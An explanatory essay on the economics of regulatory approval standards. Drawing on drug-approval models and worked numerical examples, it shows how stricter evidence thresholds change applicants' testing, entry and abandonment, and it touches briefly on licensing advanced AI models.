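# How strict approval standards affect whether applicants produce evidence at all

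## What does an applicant decide when a regulator demands evidence?

Governments allow some products, such as new medicines, to be sold only after an official body has reviewed evidence about them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and it relies mostly on clinical trials that the company has run and paid for. An authority that licensed advanced AI models before release would probably also depend on developers for evidence, since they hold the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them.

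A regulator can refuse to approve a product because the evidence is weak, but it usually cannot make a company produce stronger evidence, so the company treats producing it as a business decision. If the regulator demands more evidence, the company may test more, or it may decide that the product is no longer worth pursuing. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice, often with drug approval in mind.

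### The choices and the conflict

Suppose a company has a compound that might prevent strokes, and the regulator has announced what a trial must show. The company (the applicant) first decides whether to enter the approval process (participation). If it enters, it chooses how much evidence to gather (its testing effort). As results arrive, it can continue or drop the project (abandonment). If the results look good enough, it submits them, and the regulator approves or rejects the compound.

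Suppose a developer wants to release an AI model, and a regulator demands evidence that it will not give a novice real help in breaking into hospital networks. Current AI rules do not work quite this way, but the decision would have the same parts. The developer could pay for months of adversarial testing, stop when early results look bad, or keep the model off the market and test nothing. A "good" model is one safe enough to release, just as a good drug is one that works at an acceptable risk.

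The applicant and the regulator want different things from research. In the model in *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019), the applicant gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The applicant pays for all the research, and everyone sees the results. The applicant therefore wants evidence only as a means to approval and stops testing once it has enough. The regulator values information for its own sake and gets it free, so its only reason to limit research is that a good product helps nobody until it is approved.

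The fixed gain is a simplification, since lawsuits and lost reputation can punish the seller of a bad product. Henry and Ottaviani argue that it suits drugs because companies are largely shielded from liability unless they misrepresented their evidence. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) assumes a milder conflict, in which the company earns more from a better product but the regulator insists on higher quality than the company would. The company would therefore still sell some products that the regulator would reject. An AI developer is closer to the fixed-gain case when it would bear less of the harm from a bad release.

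### How strong is strong enough?

The approval standard is the strength of evidence that the regulator requires. Regulators can state it as a p-value threshold. A trial's p-value is the probability that a drug with no effect would have produced a result at least this favorable by luck. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the usual threshold as 0.025, one-sided, which lets through at most 25 useless drugs in every 1,000 tested. Regulators can also state the standard as a required belief, which is the probability that the product is good given everything known about it. The same draft allows this for some trials. If the probability that a drug works is 0.98, the regulator has to judge whether a 0.02 chance that it does not work is small enough. A stricter standard is a lower p-value threshold or a higher required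 belief.

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a drug works, given its trial result. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drugs work, and each drug goes through one trial. A working drug passes 80 percent of the time (a conventional figure) and a useless drug 2.5 percent of the time, so 160 working drugs and 20 useless ones pass. Someone who knows only that a drug passed should put the probability that it works at 160/180, or about 0.89, up from 0.20 before the trial. If the drug failed, the probability is 40/820, or about 0.05.

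If only 50 of the 1,000 drugs work, the same trial passes 40 of those and about 24 useless ones, so the belief that a drug works after a pass is only 0.63. The same p-value threshold can therefore amount to very different required beliefs, depending on how many of the drugs work to begin with. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the agency's June draft makes the right threshold depend on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. A threshold of 0.025 may be too lax for a drug that was unlikely to work, and a higher one may be enough for a drug with strong prior support.

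An AI regulator could in principle use either form. The first would be awkward because it requires knowing how often a dangerous model would pass a given set of tests, and there is no standard formula for calculating that.

Under any standard, a regulator may approve a bad product (a false approval, or Type I error), and a good product may go unapproved (a missed approval, or Type II error). A missed approval can happen because the regulator rejected the product, the applicant abandoned it or nobody submitted it. Suppose approving a good drug does one unit of good and approving a bad one does four units of harm. If a regulator must decide immediately and believes with probability *q* that a drug is good, it expects approval to bring a gain of *q* and a loss of 4(1 − *q*). The two are equal at *q* = 0.8, the regulator's break-even belief. For a gain *G* and a loss *L*, the break-even belief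 is *L*/(*G* + *L*). The regulator would approve a drug at *q* = 0.89 and reject one at *q* = 0.63, even though both passed the same trial.

Henry and Ottaviani prove that a regulator with the power to keep asking for evidence always holds out for a belief above its break-even point of 0.8. At exactly 0.8, approval is worth nothing to the regulator on average, so it loses nothing by waiting, and another trial might expose a bad drug. Suppose the regulator has promised approval at 0.85 and the applicant arrives with 0.89. The applicant has already spent its money, and the regulator may now do better by demanding one more trial at the applicant's expense. An applicant can anticipate this demand and may therefore never begin testing. Commitment is the regulator's ability to fix its approval rule in advance and keep to it when it would later prefer another.

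### How the FDA came to set standards in advance

American regulators gained these powers in stages. In 1905 the American Medical Association began vetting drugs for a voluntary seal that manufacturers needed to advertise in its journal, but the vetting council had no authority to require clinical studies, according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 penalized adulterated and mislabeled drugs, but companies still submitted nothing before sale and the government carried the burden of proof (Meadows 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). After a poisonous ingredient in Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug, though they could start selling if they heard nothing for 60 days. The 1962 amendments, passed after thalidomide caused birth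 defects, ended this automatic approval, required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, and let the FDA set standards for every stage of testing. Economists have argued ever since over how many new drugs the amendments prevented.

Henry and Ottaviani read this history as a sequence of three games. In the first, the applicant decides when it has enough evidence and applies for approval once. From 1938 the regulator can send the applicant back for more evidence, and from 1962 it can commit to a standard before research starts. The 1962 date is probably too early. Junod reports that for some years afterwards companies had little guidance and learned what the FDA would accept from its letters refusing approval. The agency did not define a well-controlled study until 1970, in rules that also required positive results from at least two studies before a company could contest the withdrawal of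 an older drug.

Two trials became the FDA's default requirement for new drugs too. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the new default would be one trial with confirmatory evidence. The FDA had already been moving that way in practice. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market on a single pivotal trial (one meant to support approval).

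### What a stricter standard does to applicants

A stricter standard can make the applicants who stay test more, keep others from entering, and lead some to give up earlier. The choice between requiring one trial and requiring two illustrates all three effects. Prasad and Makary put the chance that an inert substance passes at 250 in 10,000 for one trial and 6 in 10,000 for two, because it would have to pass both by luck. They also cite estimates that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. The calculation that follows assumes a cost of $100 million per trial, drugs with the same 20 percent chance of working as before, and applicants who run the second trial only if the first succeeds.

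An applicant that would earn $2 billion from approval runs a first trial under either standard. Under the stricter one, it also runs a second trial whenever the first succeeds, as the regulator hoped.

Suppose another applicant has an equally promising drug for a smaller market, where approval is worth $700 million. If the regulator requires one trial, the drug has an 18 percent chance of approval, for an expected value of $126 million, and the applicant goes ahead. If the regulator requires two, the chance falls to about 13 percent and the expected value to $90 million, which is less than the expected testing cost of $118 million. The applicant then runs no trials and produces no evidence about the drug.

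Suppose that disappointing early results cut the $2 billion applicant's belief that its drug works to 5 percent. If one successful trial would still secure approval, continuing is worth about $128 million and costs $100 million, so the applicant continues. If it needs two, continuing is worth about $65 million and costs about $106 million, so it gives up. Requiring the second trial raises its quitting belief, the probability below which further testing no longer pays, from roughly 3 percent to roughly 8 percent. Henry and Ottaviani prove that, in general, the higher the belief an applicant must reach for approval, the sooner it quits when results go against it.

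Suppose now that half of the 1,000 drugs belong to $2 billion applicants and half to $700 million applicants, and that no applicant gets early bad news.

| | One trial required | Two trials required |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants that enter | 1,000 | 500 |
| Trials run | 1,000 | 590 |
| Good drugs approved | 160 | 64 |
| Bad drugs approved | 20 | fewer than 1 |
| Good drugs that fail a trial | 40 | 36 |
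| Good drugs never tested | 0 | 100 |

Each entrant runs more trials on average under the stricter standard, but the total number of trials falls by about two fifths. The regulator's score goes up by one point for each good approval and down by four for each bad one. Requiring one trial gives a score of 80. Requiring two would give 126 if everyone still entered, so a regulator that took entry for granted would prefer that standard. But half the applicants stay out, which reduces the score to 63.

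The market values behind the table are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If only a quarter of the applicants had stayed out, two trials would still have ranked first. Of the 500 drugs that nobody tested, 400 were useless, so losing them did no harm. A standard is partly meant to deter such products, and in Carpenter and Ting's model the regulator deters the worst of them but cannot screen out those just below its approval threshold.

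A regulator that sees only submitted applications cannot tell which of these situations it is in. Under the two-trial rule it receives about 64 applications, nearly all of them sound. Its records don't include the 100 good drugs that never entered or the projects that applicants abandoned halfway, so it could easily take the quality of its files as proof that the standard works. Carpenter and Ting point out that, for regulatory agencies in general, companies decide what to submit by anticipating what the agency will do, so the agency partly determines which cases it sees.

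The FDA can see some of the projects that companies abandon, because since 1963 companies have had to file an application before they test a new drug in people. Henry and Ottaviani cite a count of 1,410 such filings in 2013. When a filing leads nowhere, the FDA can't tell from it whether the approval standard or a bad drug stopped the project. A company that gives up before human testing leaves no filing.

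Even in hindsight, the harm from approving a bad drug is much easier to document than the harm from delaying a good one. Carpenter and Ting's example of a false approval is the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist put the deaths at 27,000 to 55,000, a figure that is contested but tied to a known drug and known patients. For a harmful delay, Carpenter and Ting cite the late arrival in America of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. The physician William Wardell blamed the delay for more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find his estimate plausible, but they note that it rested on no rigorous statistical method and that they knew of nobody who had confirmed or refuted it.

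## When does a stricter standard produce more testing, and when does it produce none?

The drug companies in the example above could only run full trials of one fixed size. Real applicants also decide how many patients to enroll and what to measure, so a stricter standard can change how informative each test is as well as how many applicants test. Two simple models show both effects. Both models are static, meaning the applicant plans its whole test before seeing any results. An applicant that can stop partway faces a different problem, discussed later.

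### When the applicant designs the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far someone can sway a rational decision-maker just by choosing which investigation to run, if the law requires an honest report of the result. In one example, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the 30 guilty defendants after a perfect one. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability 0.5, which meets the judge's threshold, so she convicts 60 of the 100. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she could not do better by ignoring it.

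An applicant that can design its trial however it likes is in the same position as the prosecutor. Suppose that 30 of 100 products are good and that nobody, including the applicant, knows which. The regulator approves any product if it believes the probability that the product is good is at least *S*. The applicant's best test passes every good product and as many bad ones as the standard allows. Since the 30 good products must make up a share *S* of everything that passes, 30/*S* products can pass. In general, if the believed probability that a product is good is *q* before testing, and *S* is higher than *q*, the chance of passing is *q*/*S*.

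In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, investigation is free. Suppose instead that a test costs a fixed amount *F*, however informative it is, and that approval is worth *v* to the applicant. Let *q* be the prior probability that the applicant deserves approval, and *S* the probability the regulator requires before approving. The applicant will test only if its expected gain, *vq*/*S*, is at least *F*, so the strictest standard it will accept is *vq*/*F*. With *v* = 100, *q* = 0.3 and *F* = 40, that limit is 0.75.

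| Required belief | Good products that pass (of 30) | Bad products that pass (of 70) | Applicant's expected profit per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | no test | no test | 0 (a test would lose about 7) |

A stricter standard leads to better tests until testing would lose the applicant money. Raising the standard from 0.5 to 0.75 removes 20 of the 30 bad approvals and no good ones, because the applicant can make its test more accurate at no extra cost. The applicant's profit falls to zero at 0.75, and at 0.76 it runs no test. A very lax standard also produces no evidence. At 0.3 or below, the regulator would approve on its prior belief alone, so the applicant would have no reason to test.

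Suppose the regulator scores one point for each good approval and loses one for each bad approval, so its break-even belief is 0.5. If it also sets the standard at 0.5, the applicant supplies a test that is only just good enough, and the regulator scores zero, the same as if it had rejected everything unseen. At 0.75 it scores 20. The regulator can therefore gain from a standard stricter than its break-even belief, but it has to know roughly where the limit is above which the applicant stops testing. Setting the standard slightly too high is much worse than setting it slightly too low, since 0.70 still scores 17 and 0.76 scores zero.

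Sometimes the applicant won't accept any standard that would benefit the regulator. If the break-even belief is 0.8, as in the earlier drug example, this applicant would reject every standard the regulator could gain from.

Some laboratory evidence supports the rising part of the pattern. In an experiment by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), reported in the supplement to *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, senders chose in advance how reliably a message would reveal whether a hidden state was red or blue, and they earned money whenever a receiver guessed red. The experimenters then changed the receivers' payoffs so that a rational receiver needed to believe there was a 3/4 chance of red, instead of 1/2, before guessing it. Theory predicted that an index of the information sent would rise from 0.25 to 0.63. It rose from 0.30 to 0.42, about a third of the predicted increase. Many senders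 adapted well, but a smaller group chose messages that would have persuaded a rational receiver under the old standard but not the new one.

The experiment was not designed to show a collapse in testing, since senders paid nothing for information and had no reason to drop out. The experimenters also raised the reward for success from $2 to $3, so that in theory the stricter standard left senders no worse off. Regulators rarely raise the value of approval when they raise the standard.

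Testing stops abruptly at 0.75 because the cost is fixed. More informative tests usually cost more. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) assumes this, and Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, make the cost proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose, with the same prior belief and the same prize, that learning the truth fully would cost 61 and that partial information costs proportionally less. The applicant buys about 25 percent of the full information at a standard of 0.5 and about 30 percent at 0.65. Under stricter standards it reduces its costs by choosing a less informative test, buying 14 percent of the full information at 0.9 and none at about 0.96.

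Testing still rises and then falls, but it falls gradually instead of stopping all at once. Good products also start failing well before the applicant gives up, with about 5 of the 30 failing at a standard of 0.65 and about 21 at 0.9. With costs of this kind, a regulator would at least get some warning.

### When the applicant buys evidence by the sample

Regulators often set the general form of a test and let the applicant choose the sample size. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models an applicant that knows how effective its product is, pays a fixed cost to enter, and then pays for each sample, such as a patient in a trial. The regulator announces a p-value threshold in advance and approves any product that meets it. For cancer and heart drugs, the paper puts the cost per participant at around $130,000, in addition to median fixed costs of $648 million for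 cancer drugs and $141 million for heart drugs.

An invented case with rounder numbers shows how such an applicant behaves. Approval is worth 100, entry costs 20 and each patient costs 0.1. The existing treatment helps 50 percent of patients and the new drug helps 60 percent. That gap is a fifth of the standard deviation of a single patient's outcome, so the drug's standardized effect, δ, is 0.2. In a trial with *n* patients, it passes with a probability of approximately

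Φ(δ√*n* − *z*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the hurdle that the p-value threshold implies (1.64 at 5 percent, 2.33 at 1 percent, 3.09 at 0.1 percent). The applicant picks the *n* that maximizes 100 × Φ(δ√*n* − *z*) − 20 − 0.1*n*. The table adds a weaker drug, which helps 55 percent of patients (δ = 0.1) and is otherwise in the same position.

| p-value threshold | Stronger drug: patients | Stronger drug: chance of approval | Stronger drug: expected profit | Weaker drug: patients | Total patients |
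|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 230 | 92% | 49 | 369 | 599 |
| 1% | 322 | 90% | 37 | 0 | 322 |
| 0.1% | 445 | 87% | 23 | 0 | 445 |
| 0.01% | 562 | 85% | 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 0.001% | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stronger drug's trial grows because of a marginal condition. The applicant adds patients until one more would raise its expected revenue by exactly what that patient costs:

*v* × φ(δ√*n* − *z*) × δ/(2√*n*) = *c*

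Here *v* is the value of approval, *c* is the cost per patient and φ is the height of the normal curve. At the 5 percent threshold, the value of one more patient falls to its cost, 0.10, at 230 patients. If the regulator tightens the threshold to 1 percent and the applicant keeps its 230 patients, the chance of approval drops to 76 percent. One more patient is now worth about 0.20, twice the cost, because the likely result is closer to the minimum needed for approval and a little extra precision is more likely to decide the outcome. So the applicant keeps enrolling until it has 322 patients, when the value of another is back to 0.10.

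The larger trial restores most, but not all, of a good product's lost chance of approval. Hossain and colleagues prove that, in their model, tightening the threshold never raises that chance, however the applicant adjusts its sample. They also show that an applicant whose product is worse than the existing treatment chooses the smallest sample the rules allow, because more data would make failure more likely.

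The applicant runs a trial only if its best available plan would not lose money, which is called the participation condition. Tightening the standard lowers profit because the applicant pays for more patients and still passes less often. As the standard tightens, the regulator would see trials get larger until the applicant stops testing at around 0.0024 percent, where its trial would have about 630 patients, the most it would enroll under any standard. At 0.001 percent, the best serious trial would enroll about 674 patients and lose about 5, so the applicant enrolls nobody.

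The applicant with the weaker drug drops out much sooner, because a drug with half the effect needs four times as many patients for the same chance of passing. At a 5 percent threshold, this applicant enrolls 369 patients, for a 61 percent chance of approval and an expected profit of only 4. It drops out when the threshold is tightened to about 4 percent. At 1 percent, it would not run a serious trial even if entry were free. Its most profitable plan would be to enroll four or five patients and hope for a fluke, with less than a 2 percent chance of success.

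With one stronger and one weaker drug, tightening the standard from 5 percent to 1 percent makes the stronger drug's trial 40 percent larger, but the weaker drug is no longer tested, so the total evidence falls by nearly half. Even at 0.01 percent, the total is lower than at 5 percent. Both drugs improve on the existing treatment, so losing the weaker one's trial prevents no false approvals.

As with the two-trial rule, the result depends on the mix of applicants. Moving the threshold to 1 percent adds about 92 patients for each stronger drug and removes 369 for each weaker one. The stricter standard would therefore have raised the total number of patients if there were more than about four stronger drugs for every weaker one.

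### Strictness on purpose

Committees and employers similarly want someone else to gather information, and they often can't reward that person according to how the decision turns out. Some economists have argued that they do better by committing to a tougher rule than they would want to apply once they have the evidence.

Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, considers a group choosing between two alternatives using evidence its members collect privately. Each member puts in their own effort but shares the benefit with everyone else, so they all collect too little evidence. Li's remedy is for the group to commit to rejecting the alternative it already leans toward unless the evidence for it is preponderant.

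Suppose a hiring committee thinks a candidate is good with probability 0.6, and one member values a correct decision at 10. If nobody reads the candidate's work, the committee hires and is right 60 percent of the time. Reading the work would reveal whether the candidate is good, which adds 40 percentage points and is worth 4 to the member. Now suppose the committee has committed to rejecting anyone without strong evidence that they are good. If nobody reads, its decision is right only 40 percent of the time, so reading is worth 6. A member who puts the effort of reading at 5 on the same scale will read only under the stricter rule.

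Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, finds that this can work even when the person gathering the information agrees with the employer about the best decision in every situation. Szalay's numbers can describe a manager who must expand a plant, shrink it or leave it alone. Demand will be high with probability 3/8, medium with probability 1/4 and low with probability 3/8. If the choice is one step away from the best one, the manager and the employer each lose 4. If it is two steps away, they each lose 16. Without a study, the manager leaves the plant alone and has an expected loss of 3. A study that reveals demand removes this loss, so the manager will spend up to 3 on it.

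Suppose the employer forbids leaving the plant alone. An uninformed manager must now guess whether to expand or shrink it, with an expected loss of 7. An informed manager loses 1 on average, because the forbidden option is right only a quarter of the time, so the study is now worth 6. Szalay applies this to judges, who must convict or acquit and have no intermediate verdict available when they haven't studied the case. The benefit is greatest for moderately motivated people, because those who hardly care about the outcome won't respond much and those who care a great deal would have done the work anyway.

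A manager who can quit may need to be paid to accept the ban. If a study costs 3.5 and there is no ban, the manager skips the study and loses 3. With the ban, the manager pays for the study and loses 4.5 in total. The ban leaves the manager 1.5 worse off and the employer 2 better off, so both will accept it if the employer pays the manager an amount between 1.5 and 2. Szalay's main model includes such a payment, just large enough to keep the expert from quitting. The conclusion also holds without the payment if the expert has enough at stake to take part unpaid. Li's group can't quit because it has to choose one way or the other.

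The case for deliberate strictness therefore assumes that whoever gathers the evidence either cannot quit or would rather face the strict rule than quit. A drug applicant can quit by not applying, which, like leaving the plant alone, is the safe choice for someone who has not done the research. The regulator can't forbid that choice, as the employer can, and doesn't normally pay applicants to stay. Strictness therefore draws more evidence only from applicants with profit to spare. At the 5 percent threshold, the stronger drug's applicant had 49 to spare and the weaker drug's had 4.

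The applicant must also believe that the regulator will stick to its rule. A regulator that breaks even at a belief of 0.5 but has announced a standard of 0.75 would still gain by approving a product at 0.6. An applicant that expects it to approve anyway will design a test that barely clears 0.5, and the regulator's score returns to zero. Szalay assumes that the employer cannot reconsider, and says that relaxing this assumption would change the analysis substantially.

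Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017), in *Resisting Persuasion*, consider one way for a regulator to commit itself in advance. The regulator must decide whether to keep an industry's tax break, and the industry's lobbyists design the study that informs the decision. Keeping the tax break is right with probability 0.3. Before the study, the regulator can publicly promise to end the tax break, knowing that breaking the promise will hurt it politically. Suppose it gains 1 from a correct decision and loses 0.5 from a broken promise. To get the tax break kept, the lobbyists must then convince the regulator that keeping it is right with probability 0.75, rather than 0.5. The regulator decides correctly in 90 cases out of 100 instead of 70. But it breaks its promise in 40 of the 100 cases and loses 20 in total, so it is no better off than without the promise.

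Tsakas and colleagues show that the regulator does better if the lobbyists can't be sure how large the penalty for breaking the promise will be. If the penalty is equally likely to be 1 or 0, the lobbyists do best with a fully revealing study, and the regulator's net score rises from 70 to 85. The study costs the lobbyists nothing in this model, so they never consider going without one. If it cost 40 and keeping the tax break were worth 100, they would not commission a fully revealing study, because it would let them keep the tax break only 30 times in 100.

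## Which applicants does a strict standard keep away?

A strict standard does little harm if the applicants that give up because of it have bad products. In the earlier example of the two-trial rule, no applicant knew whether its drug worked, so the rule kept out the same share of good drugs as of useless ones. Real applicants often know more. A company that has seen its own laboratory results may strongly suspect that a compound does nothing. A strict standard can then deter applicants with bad products more than those with good ones, before anyone runs a trial.

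### Testing a worthless product is a gamble

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, considers applicants that know more than the regulator about their products. Suppose one knows that its product is worthless. The product can pass a trial only by luck, and the probability of that is the p-value threshold. The applicant pays for the trial whether or not the product passes, so testing loses money whenever

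p-value threshold × value of approval < cost of the trial

Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. At a threshold of 10 percent, a sugar pill has a 10 percent chance of passing, so testing it returns $100 million on average and is profitable. At 2.5 percent, the average return is $25 million, and the company doesn't run the trial. The break-even threshold is the cost divided by the value, here 5 percent. A product that works has more than a 5 percent chance of passing at that threshold, so its applicant still runs the trial.

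Tetenov uses this argument to explain why regulators rely on p-value thresholds at all. A regulator that only wanted the better of two treatments would approve any new one that did better in its trial, which amounts to a threshold of 50 percent. To justify a 5 percent threshold, it would have to count harm from false approvals about 102 times as heavily as benefits lost through missed ones, according to Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*. Deterring bad applications is a more believable reason for the stricter threshold. Good products are scarce, but anyone can think up thousands of bad ones, and if testing those were profitable, the regulator could face a flood of applications.

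In this model, a threshold stricter than break-even only does harm, because applicants with worthless products are already deterred at break-even and the extra strictness makes every good product less likely to pass. A regulator that has some idea of the mix of products should be slightly more lenient than break-even. The first bad products to enter would be only marginally worse than the existing treatment, so they would do almost no harm, while every good product would be more likely to pass. Tetenov proves that the best threshold moves back toward break-even as the share of bad products among potential applicants approaches 100 percent. The regulator can't easily measure that share, because it never sees the applicants it has deterred.

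Repeated attempts don't make a worthless product worth testing, since the applicant pays for each one before seeing the result. A strict standard deters less if a single payment buys many attempts. If a company measures 20 unrelated outcomes in one trial of a useless drug and can win approval on any of them at the 5 percent level, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, conclude that the regulator should tighten the threshold for each hypothesis if a study costs the same however many it covers, for example by dividing the threshold by the number of hypotheses, but that no correction is needed if costs rise in proportion to that number.

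Few applicants are certain that their product is worthless. Tetenov shows that the break-even threshold can still keep out every applicant whose product the regulator would expect to do net harm. The proof assumes that the applicant's payoff doesn't rise disproportionately with quality, which isn't true of a product with a small chance of a very large payoff. In Tetenov's example, a product has a 90 percent chance of being harmful and a 10 percent chance of being excellent. Approval earns the applicant nothing if the product is harmful and 10 if it is excellent. A product with no effect would earn 1 and a trial costs 0.5, so the break-even threshold lets a product with no effect pass 50 percent of the time. At that threshold, a harmful product passes 16 percent of the time and an excellent one 84 percent. The applicant therefore expects to make 0.34 and runs the trial. The regulator loses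 1 by approving a harmful product and gains 1 by approving an excellent one, so it expects to lose 0.06. Drug development may well include many such products, since a small share of drugs earns much of the money.

Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates the break-even threshold for actual drugs. The final stage of clinical trials, Phase III, cost $119.2 million for an average drug. Tetenov values approval at about $802 million, which is the average research spending per approved drug, because an analysis of drug sales had found that profits roughly equaled that spending. These figures give a threshold of 14.9 percent. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earned 5.5 times as much, which lowers the threshold for them to 2.7 percent. If these figures are right, one trial at the usual one-sided threshold of 2.5 percent would deter companies from testing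 worthless drugs in all but the largest markets.

### What a company reveals by paying for a trial

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, apply the argument to drugs worth up to $100 billion. They assume that final-stage trials cost $50 million per drug. They compare the two-trial rule, which passes a worthless drug 0.0625 percent of the time, with a one-trial rule that passes one 0.5 percent of the time.

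| Value of approval | Two trials: expected profit on a worthless drug | Two trials: largest possible share of false approvals | One trial: expected profit on a worthless drug | One trial: largest possible share of false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | −$49 million | 1.25% | −$45 million | 10% |
| $10 billion | −$44 million | 12.5% | $0 | no limit |
| $100 billion | +$13 million | no limit | +$450 million | no limit |

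The two-trial rule deters a company from testing a worthless drug that would earn $1 billion or $10 billion if approved, but not one that would earn $100 billion, because a 1-in-1,600 chance of $100 billion is worth $62.5 million.

The limits on false approvals come from simple accounting. Suppose 100 companies each spend $50 million to test a drug that would earn $1 billion. Together they spend $5 billion, so they lose money unless they can expect at least five approvals. Even if all 100 drugs were worthless, luck would produce only 0.0625 approvals on average. False approvals can therefore make up at most 0.0625/5, or 1.25 percent, of the total. In general, let τ be the chance that a worthless product passes, *C* the cost of testing and *R* the value of approval. If *N* applicants at least break even, they expect *NC*/*R* approvals or more, and at most *N*τ of those are false, so

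share of approvals that are false ≤ τ*R*/*C*

The regulator needs to know only that companies are not losing money on their trials overall. It doesn't need its own estimate of how many drugs work, and individual companies can be wrong about their drugs. Bates and colleagues argue that if false approvals greatly exceeded the limit, the industry would be losing very large sums, yet drug companies stay in business.

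The actual share of false approvals can be far below the limit and then jump when the threshold reaches the break-even point. In one of their examples, a trial costs 1 and approval is worth 100. One applicant in 100 has a product with an 80 percent chance of working, and the other 99 know theirs are worthless. Just below a threshold of 1 percent, only the promising applicants test, and fewer than 3 percent of approvals are false. At 1 percent, the other 99 break even. If they all enter, about 93 percent of approvals are false. The jump is so large partly because a good product passes the trial only about 9 percent of the time. Still, the example shows why a regulator would want to set the threshold somewhat below the break-even point when bad products are plentiful. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidate drugs for every one they take into final-stage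 trials.

They suggest setting the false-pass rate at a quarter of *C*/*R*, which keeps false approvals below 25 percent of all approvals. The rate would be 1.25 percent for a $1 billion drug and 0.0125 percent for a $100 billion drug. By this rule, the two-trial requirement is 20 times too strict for the smaller drug and five times too lax for the larger. They accept this share of false approvals because they judge that missing an effective drug usually harms society more than approving an ineffective one. A regulator that weighed the harm of a bad approval at four times the benefit of a good one, as in the earlier drug examples, would see a net loss from any batch in which a quarter of approvals were false.

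The results also depend heavily on the cost of trials. Bates and colleagues chose $50 million as a cautious figure, but they cite other estimates as high as $255 million and $291 million. At $255 million, the two-trial rule would deter even the $100 billion gamble. The model also leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, which add to the deterrent.

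The FDA's recent move to one trial as the default weakens the deterrent. If a trial costs $50 million and a worthless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, a single trial deters companies from testing worthless drugs only if approval is worth less than $2 billion. The FDA still requires confirmatory evidence alongside the trial, which would raise that limit to the extent that worthless drugs are unlikely to have it. Cheap tests deter much less than expensive ones, which matters for AI licences that also rely on the cost of testing to deter bad applicants.

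### The threshold that admits exactly the good products

The main results of Tetenov and of Bates and colleagues take the trial's cost and size as given. In the model of Hossain and colleagues, the applicant knows how effective its product is and chooses the trial size. An applicant with an inferior product chooses the smallest trial allowed. At any trial size, a more effective product passes more often, so if one applicant finds it worthwhile to enter, everyone with a better product does too. Each p-value threshold therefore has a minimum effectiveness below which applicants stay out. Hossain and colleagues call this minimum the participation threshold, and it rises as the standard gets stricter.

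In the earlier invented case, approval is worth 100, entry costs 20, each patient costs 0.1 and the existing treatment helps 50 percent of patients. Suppose also that the rules require at least 50 patients.

| p-value threshold | Least effective drug whose applicant enters (share of patients helped) | That drug's chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48.9% | 25% |
| 25% | 50.0% | 25% |
| 10% | 53.6% | 40% |
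| 5% | 54.7% | 55% |
| 1% | 56.4% | 70% |
| 0.0024% | 60.0% | 83% |

At a threshold of 25 percent, the drugs that enter are exactly those at least as good as the existing treatment. Hossain and colleagues call this threshold the critical p-value. A drug that only equals the existing treatment passes with a probability equal to the threshold, however many patients its applicant enrolls. The applicant therefore runs the smallest permitted trial, which costs 25, and breaks even when the threshold is 25/100. This is Tetenov's ratio of cost to value, with the cost of the smallest permitted trial as the numerator.

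A threshold stricter than 25 percent prevents no false approvals, because applicants with inferior drugs already stay out at 25 percent. But it does cause missed approvals. At 5 percent, for instance, applicants whose drugs would help between 50 and 54.7 percent of patients also stay out, and the remaining good drugs pass no more often than they would at 25 percent. Under a more lenient threshold, every good drug still enters and passes at least as often, but some inferior drugs enter too. The best threshold is therefore never stricter than the critical value, whatever the mix of products and however much weight the regulator puts on false approvals. A regulator that worries mostly about false approvals should stay close to the critical value, and one that worries more about missed approvals might go above it.

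Relaxing a strict standard can raise the failure rate among entrants, which a regulator could easily misread. The earlier example had equal numbers of two drugs, one helping 60 percent of patients and the other 55 percent. At a threshold of 1 percent, only the stronger drug entered, and it failed 10 percent of the time. At 5 percent, the stronger drug fails only 8 percent of the time, but the weaker drug also enters and fails 39 percent of the time. The failure rate among entrants therefore rises from 10 percent to nearly 24 percent, even though both drugs are better than the existing treatment and more likely to be approved than before. Someone who looked only at completed trials might conclude that the lenient standard had attracted bad products.

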